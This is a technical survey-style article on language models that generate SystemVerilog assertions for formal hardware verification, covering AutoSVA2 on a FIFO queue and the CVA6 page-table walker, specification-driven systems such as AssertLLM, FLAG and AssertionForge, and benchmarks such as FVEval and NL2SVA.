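The 23 rounds took about eight hours. GPT-4 needed less than a minute for each set and Jasper a few seconds, so the engineer spent most of the time auditing assertions and wording rules. Progress was uneven. In round 13, for instance, GPT-4 used a `foreach` loop again, despite the rule added after round 3.

Orenes-Vera and colleagues sort the errors into four classes. The first involves internal signals. The assertions are in a separate file, where `buffer_head_r` is undefined unless the module's name precedes it, as in `fifo.buffer_head_r`. Another class is syntax errors, such as the `foreach` loop where SystemVerilog requires a `generate` loop. The compiler catches both kinds. The other two classes, errors in timing and errors in meaning, are harder to find because the assertion compiles.

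An error of meaning occurred in round 16. GPT-4 wrote a correct comment, that the queue must not offer any output if all its slots are empty, and then this assertion (the clock is set elsewhere in the file):

```
(!&fifo.buffer_val_r) |-> fifo.out_val == 0
```

Each bit of `buffer_val_r` is 1 if the corresponding slot holds data. The operator `&` yields 1 only if all bits are 1, so `!&` means "at least one slot is empty". A four-slot queue holding one word meets that condition and correctly offers the word, so the assertion is false. The correct antecedent is `!(|fifo.buffer_val_r)`, which means "no slot holds data".

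Timing was among the hardest things to fix. Suppose that an empty queue with zeros in its slots accepts the number 7. The signal `in_hsk` marks the transfer, and `buffer_head_r` holds the number of the slot that receives the next word:

| cycle | in_hsk | in_data | buffer_head_r | slot 0 | slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The tick between the two cycles stores the 7 in slot 0 and moves the head to slot 1. Three attempts to express this follow, of which GPT-4 wrote the second in round 16:

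```
fifo.in_hsk |-> fifo.buffer_data_r[fifo.buffer_head_r] == fifo.in_data
fifo.in_hsk |=> fifo.buffer_data_r[fifo.buffer_head_r] == $past(fifo.in_data)
fifo.in_hsk |=> fifo.buffer_data_r[$past(fifo.buffer_head_r)] == $past(fifo.in_data)
```

The first compares slot 0 with `in_data` in cycle 0, before the tick has stored anything, and finds 0 instead of 7. The second waits one cycle, but by then the head has moved, so it compares slot 1 with 7. The third uses the head's old value and is true. Without `$past` on `in_data`, it would compare the stored 7 with 4, the value now on the input.

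Of the sixteen rules that Orenes-Vera and colleagues print, eight deal with timing. They state that a register changes one cycle after its assignment and a wire in the same cycle, and which implication arrow to use for each. They also forbid `$past` in any antecedent and in the consequent of a same-cycle assertion. These bans exclude some correct assertions, including `ack0 |-> $past(req0)` on the two-client arbiter and the reference assertion for the locked register. Little is lost, since an engineer can write the arbiter's property as `!req0 |=> !ack0`. The rules work by confining GPT-4 to a part of SVA in which it made fewer mistakes. Without them, its output was again about as poor as in round 1.

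These error rates are for 2023 models. In *From Language to Logic*, Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) report that 93.7 percent of the assertions from their agent, which queries Jasper while it works, had correct syntax and 82.0 percent were functionally correct. They used a benchmark of generated pipelines and state machines, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the queue. Wrong signal references and missing timing are still among the weaknesses of existing methods that Mashnoor and colleagues set out to fix.

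### One prompt, two answers

After the complete proof in round 23, Orenes-Vera and colleagues ran the same prompt once more. Only two of the eight assertions were the same, and one of the new ones failed because it required the queue to be empty whenever the receiver was not ready to read. The receiver's readiness is an input that the formal tool may set to any value, so nothing about the queue could make the assertion true. The prompt developed over the 23 rounds could therefore lead to a complete proof, but not on every run.

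Both sets covered the whole module by Jasper's measures: statement coverage, which counts lines of code, and toggle coverage, which counts changes in signal bits. Two assertions about storing data show how much such a score can hide. They check slot `i` of the queue, and a loop repeats them for every slot. With shorter signal names, and `empty` standing for "no slot holds data", they come to this:

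```
// round 23
(in_hsk && empty && (head == i)) |=> (slot[i] == $past(in_data))
// repeat run
add_buffer[i] |=> (slot[i] == $past(in_data))
```

The antecedent from round 23 requires an empty queue, so the assertion checks only the first word to arrive. The antecedent from the repeat run covers every word but relies on `add_buffer`, a signal the design itself uses to select the slot. If a fault made `add_buffer` select the wrong slot for the second word, both assertions would still hold.

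Two more runs tested whether GPT-4 had recognised a familiar circuit. The researchers replaced the word `fifo` throughout the code, first with `modul` and then with `multiplier`, and saw no significant change in quality. But with one run per name and so much variation between identical prompts, only a large effect would have been visible. Other names in the code, such as `buffer_head_reg`, also still suggested a queue. In the `modul` run, GPT-4 used `$countones`, which counts the 1s in a signal, for the first time and used it wrongly, so the list needed another rule.

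### The page-table walker of CVA6

Orenes-Vera and colleagues then moved to CVA6 (formerly Ariane), the RISC-V processor core on which they had tested AutoSVA. RISC-V is an open instruction set. They chose the translation look-aside buffer (TLB) and the page-table walker, two parts of the core's memory management unit. The TLB stores recent address translations, and the page-table walker fetches missing ones from memory.

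GPT-4 could handle only about 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, including both the prompt and the answer. On modules of this size, it produced better assertions when the researchers removed the comments from the RTL. This saved space but also removed any English explanations of the designers' intent. The researchers recommend splitting the code for modules longer than about 500 lines.

They measured coverage by adding batches of GPT-4's assertions to the ones that AutoSVA had already generated. A batch is the output of one prompt. The table gives the combined coverage as a multiple of AutoSVA's alone:

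| module and measure | 1 batch | 3 batches | 6 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| page-table walker, statements | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| page-table walker, toggles | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| TLB, statements | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| TLB, toggles | 2.12 | 3.67 | 3.74 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to six times is in statement coverage of the TLB, which means that AutoSVA alone had covered at most a sixth of the TLB's statements. The two methods complemented each other on the page-table walker, where adding AutoSVA's assertions to GPT-4's raised statement coverage by a factor of 1.59. GPT-4 mostly wrote assertions about internal signals, while AutoSVA follows requests from one end of a module to the other. False assertions also count towards these figures, as Orenes-Vera and colleagues note, so high coverage does not imply that the assertions are correct.

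The bug was in the page-table walker. When the processor flushes the walker, the walker abandons its current lookup, but a response from memory may still be pending. According to *ptw* (niwis, 2024), a copy of the developer's note on the repair, the walker should stay in a state called `WAIT_RVALID` until that response arrives. Instead it returned to its idle state after one cycle, so a late response could reach it when it was no longer waiting for one.

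This assertion exposed the fault:

```
(ptw.state_q == WAIT_RVALID) && !ptw.data_rvalid_q
    |=> ptw.state_q == WAIT_RVALID
```

The assertion requires that if the walker is waiting and no answer has arrived, it must still be waiting in the next cycle. Jasper found a run of the faulty code that violated this requirement. After the researchers applied the repair, Jasper proved the assertion within seconds.

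CVA6's developers had already found and fixed the bug before this experiment. Orenes-Vera and colleagues came across it in the project's history, noticed that AutoSVA had missed it, and set out to test whether GPT-4's assertions would catch it. They also added to the prompt an instruction to write assertions about when state machines change or keep their state, which is the kind of assertion this bug violates.

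The first three batches contained 36 assertions. After half an hour of auditing, the engineers found one that failed and could have uncovered the bug with some refinement. By the sixth batch, after 80 assertions, GPT-4 had produced the version above, which needed no correction. All this took less than an hour, but the engineers knew what they were looking for. Otherwise, they would have had to work out for each counterexample whether the assertion or the processor was wrong. Orenes-Vera and colleagues did not attempt this for the two modules, since it would have required a specification or a better understanding of the design. The paper does not report how many of the 80 assertions failed because the assertions themselves were wrong.

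Coverage would have been a poor guide to when to stop. The assertion that exposed the bug appeared between the third and sixth batches, while statement coverage of the walker rose only from 1.23 to 1.25 times AutoSVA's and toggle coverage did not change.

### Correct assertions from faulty code

Orenes-Vera and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can write correct assertions from faulty RTL without copying its errors. They attribute this to the model producing slightly different assertions each time, which also means it sometimes writes false ones for correct code.

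Besides the page-table walker, their evidence comes from a queue that GPT-4 designed from a description of about 50 words. GPT-4 then wrote eleven assertions from its own RTL. Five failed because the assertions were wrong, and one correct assertion failed because the RTL was wrong. Another, about the signals for "empty" and "full", failed because of errors in both the assertion and the RTL. The engineers repaired the assertions where they could and gave them to GPT-4 along with the original description. The second version of the queue no longer had the bug that the correct assertion had exposed, but the assertion about "empty" and "full" still failed, partly because the RTL still compared two pointers incorrectly and partly because the engineers had made a mistake when they repaired the assertion.

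The claim therefore rests on two modules, which are enough to show that GPT-4 does not always copy a fault, but not how often it does. Measuring that would require planting many bugs in correct designs, generating assertions from each faulty version and counting how many bugs the assertions catch. In the walker, the names `WAIT_RVALID` and `data_rvalid_q` also make the correct rule almost explicit. The renaming test on the queue did not remove such hints.

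Kande and colleagues compared faulty and correct code directly. With the longest comment, 48.79 percent of Codex's assertions were correct when the prompt contained correct RTL, 45.59 percent when it contained faulty RTL and 48.83 percent when it contained none. Faulty RTL lowered the rate by only about three percentage points, but the comment already described the intended behaviour in full, so Codex needed little information from the code. The result is reassuring for an engineer who supplies a precise sentence, but it is weak evidence about AutoSVA2's setting, in which the code is the only source.

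A copied fault is harder to notice than the errors on the queue because it produces no counterexample. An assertion that allowed the walker to leave `WAIT_RVALID` early would have passed on the faulty processor. Hassan, Nadeem and colleagues warn in *Prompt. Verify. Repeat. LLMs in the Hardware Verification Cycle* that such a pass creates a false sense of security. Orenes-Vera and colleagues therefore ask engineers to audit the proven assertions as well as the failed ones.

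Experiments from 2026 measure the problem on more bugs. *CHARGE*, for example, generates security assertions from unverified RTL using CWE, a public catalogue of known types of weakness, so the model's expectations do not come only from the code. Its assertions detected 27 of 42 bugs.

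## 2024 to 2026: from whole specifications to assertions

In the 2023 experiments, either someone had already written the requirement as a sentence, or GPT-4 had to infer it from the code. Engineers usually start from a specification, a long document of prose, tables and timing diagrams. *AssertionForge* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025), for example, used specifications of 102 pages for an Ethernet controller and 129 pages for a small microcontroller. A system that reads such a document has to decide which statements need checking, find the signals they refer to, and work out the clock cycle in which each condition applies.

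### A bus rule from sentence to assertion

AXI, a widely used standard for connections inside a chip, shows how much can go wrong with even a simple requirement. The sender raises a VALID signal to offer data, and the receiver raises READY to accept it. The transfer happens in a cycle when both are high. Until then, the sender must keep VALID high and leave the data unchanged.

The description of this handshake uses generic signal names, so a system has to recognise that the rule applies to all five AXI channels. The write data channel uses `WVALID`, `WREADY` and `WDATA`, but a model might pair `WREADY` with `AWVALID`, which belongs to the write address channel. It might also mishandle AXI's reset, `ARESETn`, which is active low. If it copies the usual pattern and writes `disable iff (ARESETn)`, the tool checks the property only during reset.

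For a module that sends write data, the rule comes to two assertions:

```
default clocking cb @(posedge ACLK); endclocking
default disable iff (!ARESETn);

hold_valid: assert property ((WVALID && !WREADY) |=> WVALID);
hold_data:  assert property ((WVALID && !WREADY) |=> $stable(WDATA));
```

`$stable(x)` means that `x` has the same value as one cycle earlier. In the following correct transfer, the sender has to wait for one cycle:

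| cycle | WVALID | WREADY | WDATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

*FLAG* (Shih, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier systems translated "remain stable" directly into `$stable` but used the same-cycle arrow. In cycle 1, that version of `hold_data` compares 7 with 3, the value from before the offer, and rejects a correct transfer. If the sender changed the data to 9 in cycle 2, the receiver would accept the wrong value, and the assertion would miss the fault because it does not check cycles in which `WREADY` is high.

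The same misread delay turns `hold_valid` into `(WVALID && !WREADY) |-> WVALID`. This is true of every circuit, because the consequent repeats part of the antecedent, so proving it gives no information about the design. In the other assertion, the mistake causes a false alarm instead.

Even the correct assertions fail if the module under test is the receiver, because `WVALID` is then an input and the tool may lower it at any time. The rule then has to become an assumption, and a model can't determine this without information about which side of the connection the module is on.

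FLAG, which Shih and colleagues developed at Princeton, does not ask a model to write assertions. It fills templates with signal names to produce every candidate of a few simple shapes, and then removes those that contradict the specification's timing diagrams. The table above could be such a diagram if it left the data in cycle 0 open. Let D be a formula that describes the diagram and P the candidate. A SAT solver looks for values that satisfy

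```
D ∧ ¬P
```

It finds some for the faulty `hold_data`, since any value other than 7 in cycle 0 works, but none for the correct one, because the diagram shows the same data in cycles 1 and 2. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 then picks the remaining candidates that match the text.

For the AXI handshake, the solver reduced 254 candidates to 35, and o1 reduced those to three, including both rules the researchers wanted. Across AXI and four other protocols, FLAG recovered 53 of 58 rules. On PCI, an older and more complicated bus, it recovered only 6 of 27.

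Part of the trouble with PCI was the length of the list of candidates. In one test, 2,464 remained after the solver filtered the list, including two rules that follow from the text, and o1 missed both. With the original text, o1 found them only after the researchers cut the list to 20. When they replaced the text with a direct statement of the two rules, o1 found them in a list of 100 but still missed them in a list of 500. FLAG also needs an engineer to select the relevant passages and signals, and to convert diagrams to values by hand because language models often misread diagrams.

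### Before or after the RTL exists

Designers write the RTL from the specification, so a system can generate assertions before or after the RTL exists. Zheng and colleagues call these approaches pre-RTL and post-RTL. Suppose a designer's faulty sender lowers `WVALID` after eight cycles without an answer. A model given only the specification cannot copy this fault, and `hold_valid` exposes it. A model that is also given the code may treat the timeout as intended behavior and add an exception for it to the antecedent, which hides the fault.

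However, the code supplies details that specifications tend to omit, such as the names of internal signals and the exact number of cycles a module takes to respond. For example, if the specification of the two-client arbiter required only a prompt grant, a model could easily write the false property `ack_next`.

In practice, the two approaches overlap. The pre-RTL systems described next, AssertLLM and Spec2Assertion, do not read the circuit's logic, so they can avoid copying its errors. However, both receive a list of signals, and AssertLLM's list includes internal wires and registers, which designers usually name only when they write the RTL. An engineer therefore could not run either system in quite the same way before any code exists.

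### Dividing the reading into steps

In *AssertLLM*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2024) present what they believe is the first system to generate assertions from complete specification documents. It uses three customised copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. The first copy fills in a form for each signal, with its name, definition, function and the other signals it interacts with. For `WVALID`, the form should combine the entry in the signal table with the rule from the handshake chapter. The second copy describes the timing diagrams in words. The third writes assertions from the forms and descriptions, using passages retrieved from SVA textbooks. Bai and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of AssertLLM, describe a separate step that maps the specification's terms to signal definitions.

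On a controller for I2C, a simple two-wire bus, AssertLLM generated 65 assertions. All of them compiled, and 56 (86 percent) passed, meaning that Jasper found no counterexample within five hours. GPT-4o without the division of labour produced 75 assertions, of which 8 passed. The other two test designs perform arithmetic for elliptic-curve cryptography. Across all three designs, 90 of AssertLLM's 102 assertions passed.

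Of the 65 assertions for I2C, 23 check only that a signal has the specified number of bits, and all 23 passed. Without them the pass rate is 33 of 42, or 79 percent. The cone-of-influence figures are even less informative, because GPT-4o's eight passing assertions covered 82 percent of the design by this measure and AssertLLM's 56 covered 93 percent.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Spec2Assertion*, consider width checks trivial, since simpler tools can do them. Their system keeps only statements that connect a cause to an effect, and it approaches the final notation gradually:

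1. GPT-4o reads the specification in short segments, along with sentence patterns to look for and its own most recent findings, and lists what the document states about each signal's behaviour.
2. A script removes duplicates. GPT-4o then replaces descriptions such as "data to be written to the bus" with signal names and discards statements without a cause and an effect.
3. GPT-4o reasons step by step to rewrite each statement in precise, semi-formal language. If a statement contains several requirements, it separates them.
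4. GPT-4o splits each requirement into antecedent and consequent, and a script assembles the assertion.

The separation in step 3 matters for sentences like one that Wu and colleagues take from the specification of a crossbar, a switch that connects several inputs to several outputs. According to that sentence, the crossbar serves requests in order of arrival, and if two arrive together, the input with higher priority goes first. A model that translates the sentence in one go can easily omit the rule for ties, which most of the assertions on the two-client arbiter also missed.

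Wu and colleagues tested Spec2Assertion on four designs of 400 to 1,200 lines. Of its 479 assertions, 118 passed the formal check. Their reimplementation of AssertLLM, which also used GPT-4o, produced 388 assertions, of which 64 passed, and GoldMine produced 20 that passed. Syntax was no longer the main obstacle, since 152 of the 153 assertions for the crossbar compiled but only 15 passed. Splitting a requirement into an antecedent and a consequent prevents malformed code, but the model still has to determine whether the consequent applies in the same cycle or the next one.

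Some of the failures may not be caused by errors in the assertions. Wu and colleagues note that if the specification omits input restrictions, the tool explores situations that would never arise in operation. An assertion of `hold_valid` on the receiving side fails for this reason.

The steps also keep the output manageable. On a UART, a serial interface, leaving out step 2 raised the number of assertions from 54 to 180, but passing assertions rose only from 17 to 19. An engineer would have had to look through more than a hundred extra failures to gain two that passed.

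### Joining the specification to the code

AssertionForge, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses both the specification and the RTL. It builds a knowledge graph, whose nodes include modules, signals and registers and whose links are relations such as "contains" or "connects to". GPT-4o extracts the first version from the specification. A conventional parser then adds the RTL's internal signals, assignments and state machines. The system joins the two parts by matching names, either exactly or allowing for some differences in spelling. This works if the specification's VALID appears as `wvalid` in the code, but it would fail if the designer had named the register `pending_q`.

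For each signal in the specification, AssertionForge collects passages that mention it and also explores the graph with random walks. At every step, the probability of moving to a neighbouring node c is proportional to

```
0.3·I(c) + 0.5·D(c) + 0.2·N(c)
```

I(c) is higher for nodes with many links. D(c) is the share of the specification's other signals that the walk can reach by a shortest path through c, and N(c) is 1 if the walk has not visited c yet and 0 otherwise. The system makes 70 walks of up to 100 steps per signal. On the UART, one walk led from `tx_busy` through two modules to `new_tx_data`. A search for either name might miss this connection. GPT-4o then discards the less useful passages and paths and writes assertions from the rest.

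Bai and colleagues compared the system with AssertLLM and with a variant whose graph came from the specification alone, all with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of assertions that Jasper proved, out of all that each system generated:

| design | AssertLLM | graph from specification only | full AssertionForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge between two buses | 56 of 221 | 22 of 188 | 220 of 615 |
| Ethernet transmit control | 15 of 520 | 42 of 1,345 | 208 of 1,673 |
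| openMSP430 microcontroller | 55 of 409 | 106 of 1,123 | 327 of 1,600 |
| SOCKIT bus controller | 13 of 118 | 41 of 393 | 49 of 448 |
| UART | 29 of 249 | 28 of 233 | 27 of 253 |

In relative terms, the RTL helped most on the bus bridge, where the number of proofs rose from 22 to 220. It did not help on the UART. Some of the gain over AssertLLM comes from generating more assertions. On SOCKIT, AssertionForge proved almost four times as many assertions as AssertLLM but also generated almost four times as many, so the success rate stayed at about 11 percent.

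Pasting both the specification and the RTL into the prompt gave the worst results. For the UART, the model wrote 91 assertions, and Jasper proved 9 of them. Evidently, giving the model both sources is not enough if it has to find the relevant parts itself.

Counting proofs also rewards empty assertions. Bai and colleagues print this one for the Ethernet design as an example of high quality:

```
((WillSendControlFrame && TxStartFrmIn) && !TxEndFrmIn)
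    |-> WillSendControlFrame
```

The accompanying plan requires `WillSendControlFrame` to stay high until the frame ends. But the assertion uses the same-cycle arrow, so it requires only that the signal be high whenever it is high, which no RTL could violate. The faulty `hold_valid` has the same mistake.

### Narrowing down the design

As designs grow, a model needs help finding the relevant code. In *PALM*, Afsharmazayejani and Tan (2026) asked which parts of this job a language model should do. They started from eight security properties in plain language, such as the requirement that a state machine never enter an undefined state. Each property must be tied to a module and its signals before anyone can write the assertion.

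PALM can do this with program analysis. It parses the RTL, looks for the module whose name most resembles an expected one, and selects signals by comparing the module with a small reference design that has the same function. Alternatively, a language model reads the code and names the module and signals. The assertion itself can likewise come from a model or from a fixed template. Afsharmazayejani and Tan ran all four combinations on 22 designs, mostly encryption circuits, for a total of 60 tests each:

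| who finds the signals | who writes the assertion | compiled | proven | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| program analysis | language model | 56 | 27 | 1,690 s |
| program analysis | template | 43 | 25 | 43 s |
| language model | template | 50 | 24 | 350 s |
| language model | language model | 35 | 16 | 3,254 s |

The model was a small one from OpenAI, which the researchers call gpt-4o-mini in the text and o4-mini in a chart. The results are clear evidence against leaving everything to such a model. The benefit of the best combination is less clear, because it proved only two more assertions than the version without a language model and took about 40 times as long. It also had the advantage of up to five repair attempts after tool errors, a technique developed much further in later agents. Program analysis can fail too, since a search by module name doesn't find a function that the designer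 implemented inside a larger module.

PALM needs to be told which property to check. AgileAssert, a system that Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From Indiscriminate to Targeted*, describe, first decides which signals deserve an assertion. It draws a graph of the RTL with an arrow from each signal to every signal that depends on it, and gives each signal v a score:

```
Score(v) = 0.45·PR(v) + 0.25·Obs(v) + 0.20·Out(v) + 0.10·Mux(v)
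```

PR is PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, and is high for signals that many important signals feed into. Obs counts the outgoing connections of all signals upstream of v, and Out adds the same count again if v is an output. Mux counts the signals that v controls through conditions such as `if` and `case`. AgileAssert works down the ranking and skips any signal whose upstream and downstream logic overlaps too much with that of a signal it has already chosen. AgileAssert then gives the model an overview of the design and only the code that the chosen signal depends on.

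Wang and colleagues tested AgileAssert with GPT-5.1 on three single-purpose blocks and three processor cores. They ran three baselines with the same model: AssertLLM, AssertMiner and the system from *AssertGen* (2025), which links the specification's objectives to chains of RTL signals. AgileAssert reached higher coverage than the baselines on nearly every measure, with 67 percent fewer assertions on average. On the largest core, e203, AssertMiner's input exceeded the model's limit, and AssertLLM's only correct assertions were width checks.

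The 67 percent depends on hindsight, however. The researchers added signals one at a time until AgileAssert had overtaken the baselines or was about to exceed their number of assertions. An engineer with a new design has no baseline results to show when to stop. AgileAssert was also less accurate on the larger designs, with an average of 68 percent of assertions correct on the cores, compared with 89 percent on the blocks.

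The table shows what the assertions for the five top-ranked signals achieved. Coverage here means the cone of influence, as a share of the largest cone that any assertion set in the comparison reached:

| design | correct assertions | coverage | injected faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2C | 28 | 97.5% | 13.5% |
| SHA3 | 36 | 78.3% | 23.9% |
| Pairing | 15 | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| picorv32 | 7 | 51.9% | 7.0% |
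| tinyriscv | 21 | 86.6% | 2.7% |
| e203 | 8 | 73.2% | 0.9% |

On Pairing, one assertion about the top-ranked signal gave 99.5 percent coverage but detected only 0.5 percent of the faults. The top-ranked signals are connected to almost everything, so an assertion about one of them has a huge cone of influence. Most faults within that cone do not make the assertion fail.

Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026), in *STELLAR*, narrow the task differently, by giving the model examples from earlier projects. A search by wording would look for code with similar names, but names reveal little about structure. These two fragments behave in the same way:

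```
if (rst) ack  <= 0; else ack  <= req;
if (ack) done <= 0; else done <= go;
```

STELLAR reduces each block of RTL to a fingerprint that records its clocking, the nesting of its conditions and its types of assignment, but no names. It then retrieves the blocks with the most similar fingerprints, together with their assertions. In a test with 100 blocks, the researchers renamed 30 percent of the identifiers and searched for the original version of each block. The original was among the top ten results 99 percent of the time with STELLAR, compared with 20 percent for a search on the raw code.

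The prompt also gives the number of paths through the block's conditions and requires exactly one assertion for each. On about 5,000 snippets from VERT, a dataset for training and testing models on assertions, GPT-4o mini covered every path in half of the blocks without STELLAR and in nearly all with it. The share of assertions that compiled rose from 85 to 99.8 percent. The examples came from the same dataset, so many may have closely resembled the test snippets. On a complete I2C controller, cone-of-influence coverage still rose from 38 to 81 percent.

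Path coverage does not measure agreement with a specification. STELLAR works from the RTL, as GoldMine does, so if a designer swapped a tie rule by mistake, STELLAR would write the mistaken rule as an assertion, and path coverage would still be complete.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

AssertLLM's 86 percent, Spec2Assertion's 25 and PALM's 45 look like entries in a league table. But AssertLLM's own results vary just as widely, depending on who ran it. All the runs below used GPT-4o:

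| who ran AssertLLM | design | assertions | passed or correct | share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | I2C | 65 | 56 | 86% |
| Wu and colleagues | I2C | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Wu and colleagues | SOCKIT | 109 | 27 | 25% |
| Bai and colleagues | SOCKIT | 118 | 13 | 11% |
| Shih and colleagues | Q-Channel protocol | 38 | 3 | 8% |

Wu and colleagues had to rebuild AssertLLM from its description because the published material lacked important details. For I2C, their version generated twice as many assertions as the original, but fewer than half as many passed. The prompts probably differed, and researchers have more reason to tune their own system than a competitor's.

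The studies also define success differently. Yan and colleagues count an assertion as passed if Jasper finds no counterexample within five hours, which includes cases the tool could not decide. Shih and colleagues had no circuit to test against and compared each assertion with the protocol document by hand. Wang and colleagues allow up to three attempts per signal and keep only assertions that pass, so their coverage figures don't reflect the failures an engineer would have to sort through.

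Wang and colleagues explain that the denominator for coverage can also differ between two sets of assertions, because Jasper calculates coverage within the cone of influence of the assertions it receives. Their correction makes coverage comparable between systems in the same experiment, but not with systems in other experiments.

Comparisons within one experiment, such as PALM's four combinations, are more reliable because the design, model and tool settings stay the same. But even there, a pass shows only that an assertion agrees with a circuit the researchers take to be correct, not how many of the specification's requirements the assertions cover. Shih and colleagues counted this coverage for Q-Channel, a simple protocol for saving power. AssertLLM covered 2 of the 13 rules with GPT-4o and 5 with o1. FLAG covered all 13, though with passages and diagrams that a person had selected. Newer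 evaluations also look beyond the pass rate. *AssertLLM2* (2026) tests whether assertions detect injected bugs, and SpecAlign compares assertions with the specification itself.

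## 2024 to 2026: benchmarks and models trained to write assertions

Results are easier to compare when every model gets the same tasks and the same scoring. For formal verification, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FVEval*, published the first broad benchmark of this kind. Earlier studies had typically tested models on fewer than 20 hand-picked problems. FVEval has three parts:

- NL2SVA-Human contains 79 assertions that verification engineers wrote for common circuits such as queues, arbiters, counters and memories. The model gets an English description of one assertion, along with the testbench (the checking code around the design) without its assertions.
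- NL2SVA-Machine contains 300 assertions that a program assembled at random from operators and invented signal names such as `sig_D`. GPT-4o described each one in English, a second model checked the descriptions, and people reviewed the results.
- Design2SVA contains 192 generated circuits, half of them arithmetic pipelines and half state machines. The model gets only the RTL and has to write the assertion that is most important to verify.

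### Scoring by equivalence

Both NL2SVA tasks come with reference assertions. Kang and colleagues score each answer with a function that Cadence implemented in Jasper, which tries to prove that the answer and the reference imply each other. An answer is correct if both proofs succeed and partially correct if only one does. Comparing the text would be a poor test because assertions such as `!(ack0 && ack1)` and `ack0 |-> !ack1` look different but mean the same thing. On the human-written tasks, Kang and colleagues found almost no correlation between textual similarity and correctness.

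Suppose the description requires an acknowledgement one cycle after every request:

```
reference:  req |=> ack
answer A:   req |-> ack
answer B:   req |-> ##[1:2] ack
```

Answer A is one cycle early, while answer B allows a delay of one or two cycles. To compare an answer with the reference, a tool can assume the reference and try to prove the answer, then swap the roles. No circuit restricts `req` and `ack` here, so the tool may give them any values. For answer A, two traces with a single request in cycle 0 settle the matter:

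| ack in cycle 0 | ack in cycle 1 | reference | answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | holds | fails |
| 1 | 0 | fails | holds |

Neither answer A nor the reference implies the other, so A gets no credit. The reference implies answer B, because an acknowledgement in the next cycle falls within B's window. But B also accepts an acknowledgement two cycles after the request, which the reference forbids, so B is weaker than the reference and gets partial credit.

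A check against a circuit could miss both errors. If the circuit raises `ack` together with `req` and holds it for one more cycle, the tool proves all three assertions.

Partial credit can be misleading, however. One FVEval task asks for an assertion that a write to a queue eventually leads to a read:

```
reference:  wr_push |-> strong(##[0:$] rd_pop)
GPT-4o:     wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop
```

The `$` means the delay has no upper limit, and `strong` makes waiting forever a violation. GPT-4o left out `strong`. Without it, SVA does not treat an unfinished wait as a violation, and a read could always still come, so no circuit can violate the assertion. FVEval counts the answer as partially correct because every assertion implies one that is always true, so an answer that checks nothing would earn partial credit on every task.

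### Benchmarks that start from code

Design2SVA has no reference assertions, so an answer counts as correct if Jasper proves it. In one of the generated state machines, state 10 leads to state 00, 01 or 11, depending on the inputs. GPT-4o wrote this assertion, and Jasper proved it:

```
state == 2'b10 |->
  (next_state == 2'b00 || next_state == 2'b01 || next_state == 2'b11)
```

The assertion only rules out the machine staying in state 10. It would still hold if the designer had swapped the conditions for 00 and 01.

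AssertionBench, described in *Are LLMs Ready for Practical Adoption for Assertion Generation?* (Pulavarthi, Nandal and colleagues, 2025), also measures how many assertions are proved. Its 100 designs come from the open-source collection OpenCores and range from 10 to about 1,150 lines. The prompt shows one or five small example circuits, such as an adder, with assertions that GoldMine or HARM mined from them. The model then writes assertions for a new design, GPT-3.5 repairs the syntax, and Jasper checks the result. None of the four models tested, including GPT-4o, averaged more than 44 percent valid assertions. That figure includes vacuous proofs, so `both_high` on the two-client arbiter would count as a success.

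CVDP, a suite of 783 hardware problems, has 98 assertion tasks written by people, according to Zheng and colleagues. Of these, 68 need a single answer and 30 are for agents. Zheng and colleagues describe the scoring in one place as simulation with a test harness and in another as a checklist with a syntax check. Either method would be weaker evidence than an equivalence proof.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

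Progress is clearest on the NL2SVA tasks, because later researchers used the same kind of scoring. In *QiMeng-CodeV-SVA*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of Spec2Assertion, tested several general models alongside CodeV-SVA, a family of models they trained for this task. In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) then trained a smaller model with CodeV-SVA as its teacher. The table gives the share of fully equivalent answers on a single attempt. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

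| model | tested by | NL2SVA-Human | NL2SVA-Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Kang and colleagues | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | Wu and colleagues | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 | Wu and colleagues | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | Wu and colleagues | 74.6% | 81.0% |
| CodeV-SVA, 14 billion | Wu and colleagues | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Zou's model, 7 billion | Zou and colleagues | 78.8% | 87.0% |

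The best score on NL2SVA-Human rose from 45.6 to 78.8 percent, but this overstates how much the models improved. The two rows for GPT-4o alone differ by more than half that amount. The November version of GPT-4o may have been better, but Wu and colleagues also had experts correct or remove faulty tests, and they averaged the scores of 32 answers per task, while Kang and colleagues used one answer.

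Small differences between the top models mean little with only 79 tasks. The last two rows differ by three points, which is fewer than three tasks, and their 95 percent confidence intervals largely overlap (67.1 to 84.8 percent for CodeV-SVA and 69.6 to 87.3 percent for Zou's model).

Most of the tasks also do not test timing. Zou and colleagues found that 62 of the 79 human-written references contain no delay, implication arrow or "eventually". The same is true of 189 of the 300 machine-made ones. The 7-billion-parameter model and its teacher both solve 92.6 percent of those 189, so the smaller model's entire advantage on NL2SVA-Machine comes from the assertions about timing.

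Four of the six models that Kang and colleagues tested on Design2SVA did better on state machines than on pipelines. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a provable assertion in one attempt for 42.7 percent of the state machines and 17.5 percent of the pipelines. With five attempts, the figures rose to 90.6 and 50 percent. Extra attempts are useful here because an engineer can run the formal tool and keep whatever it proves. They help less with translation because, outside a benchmark, the engineer has no reference answer to show which of the five is correct. Researchers have since used Design2SVA to test agents such as ProofLoop, which query the formal tool as they work.

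### Making training data

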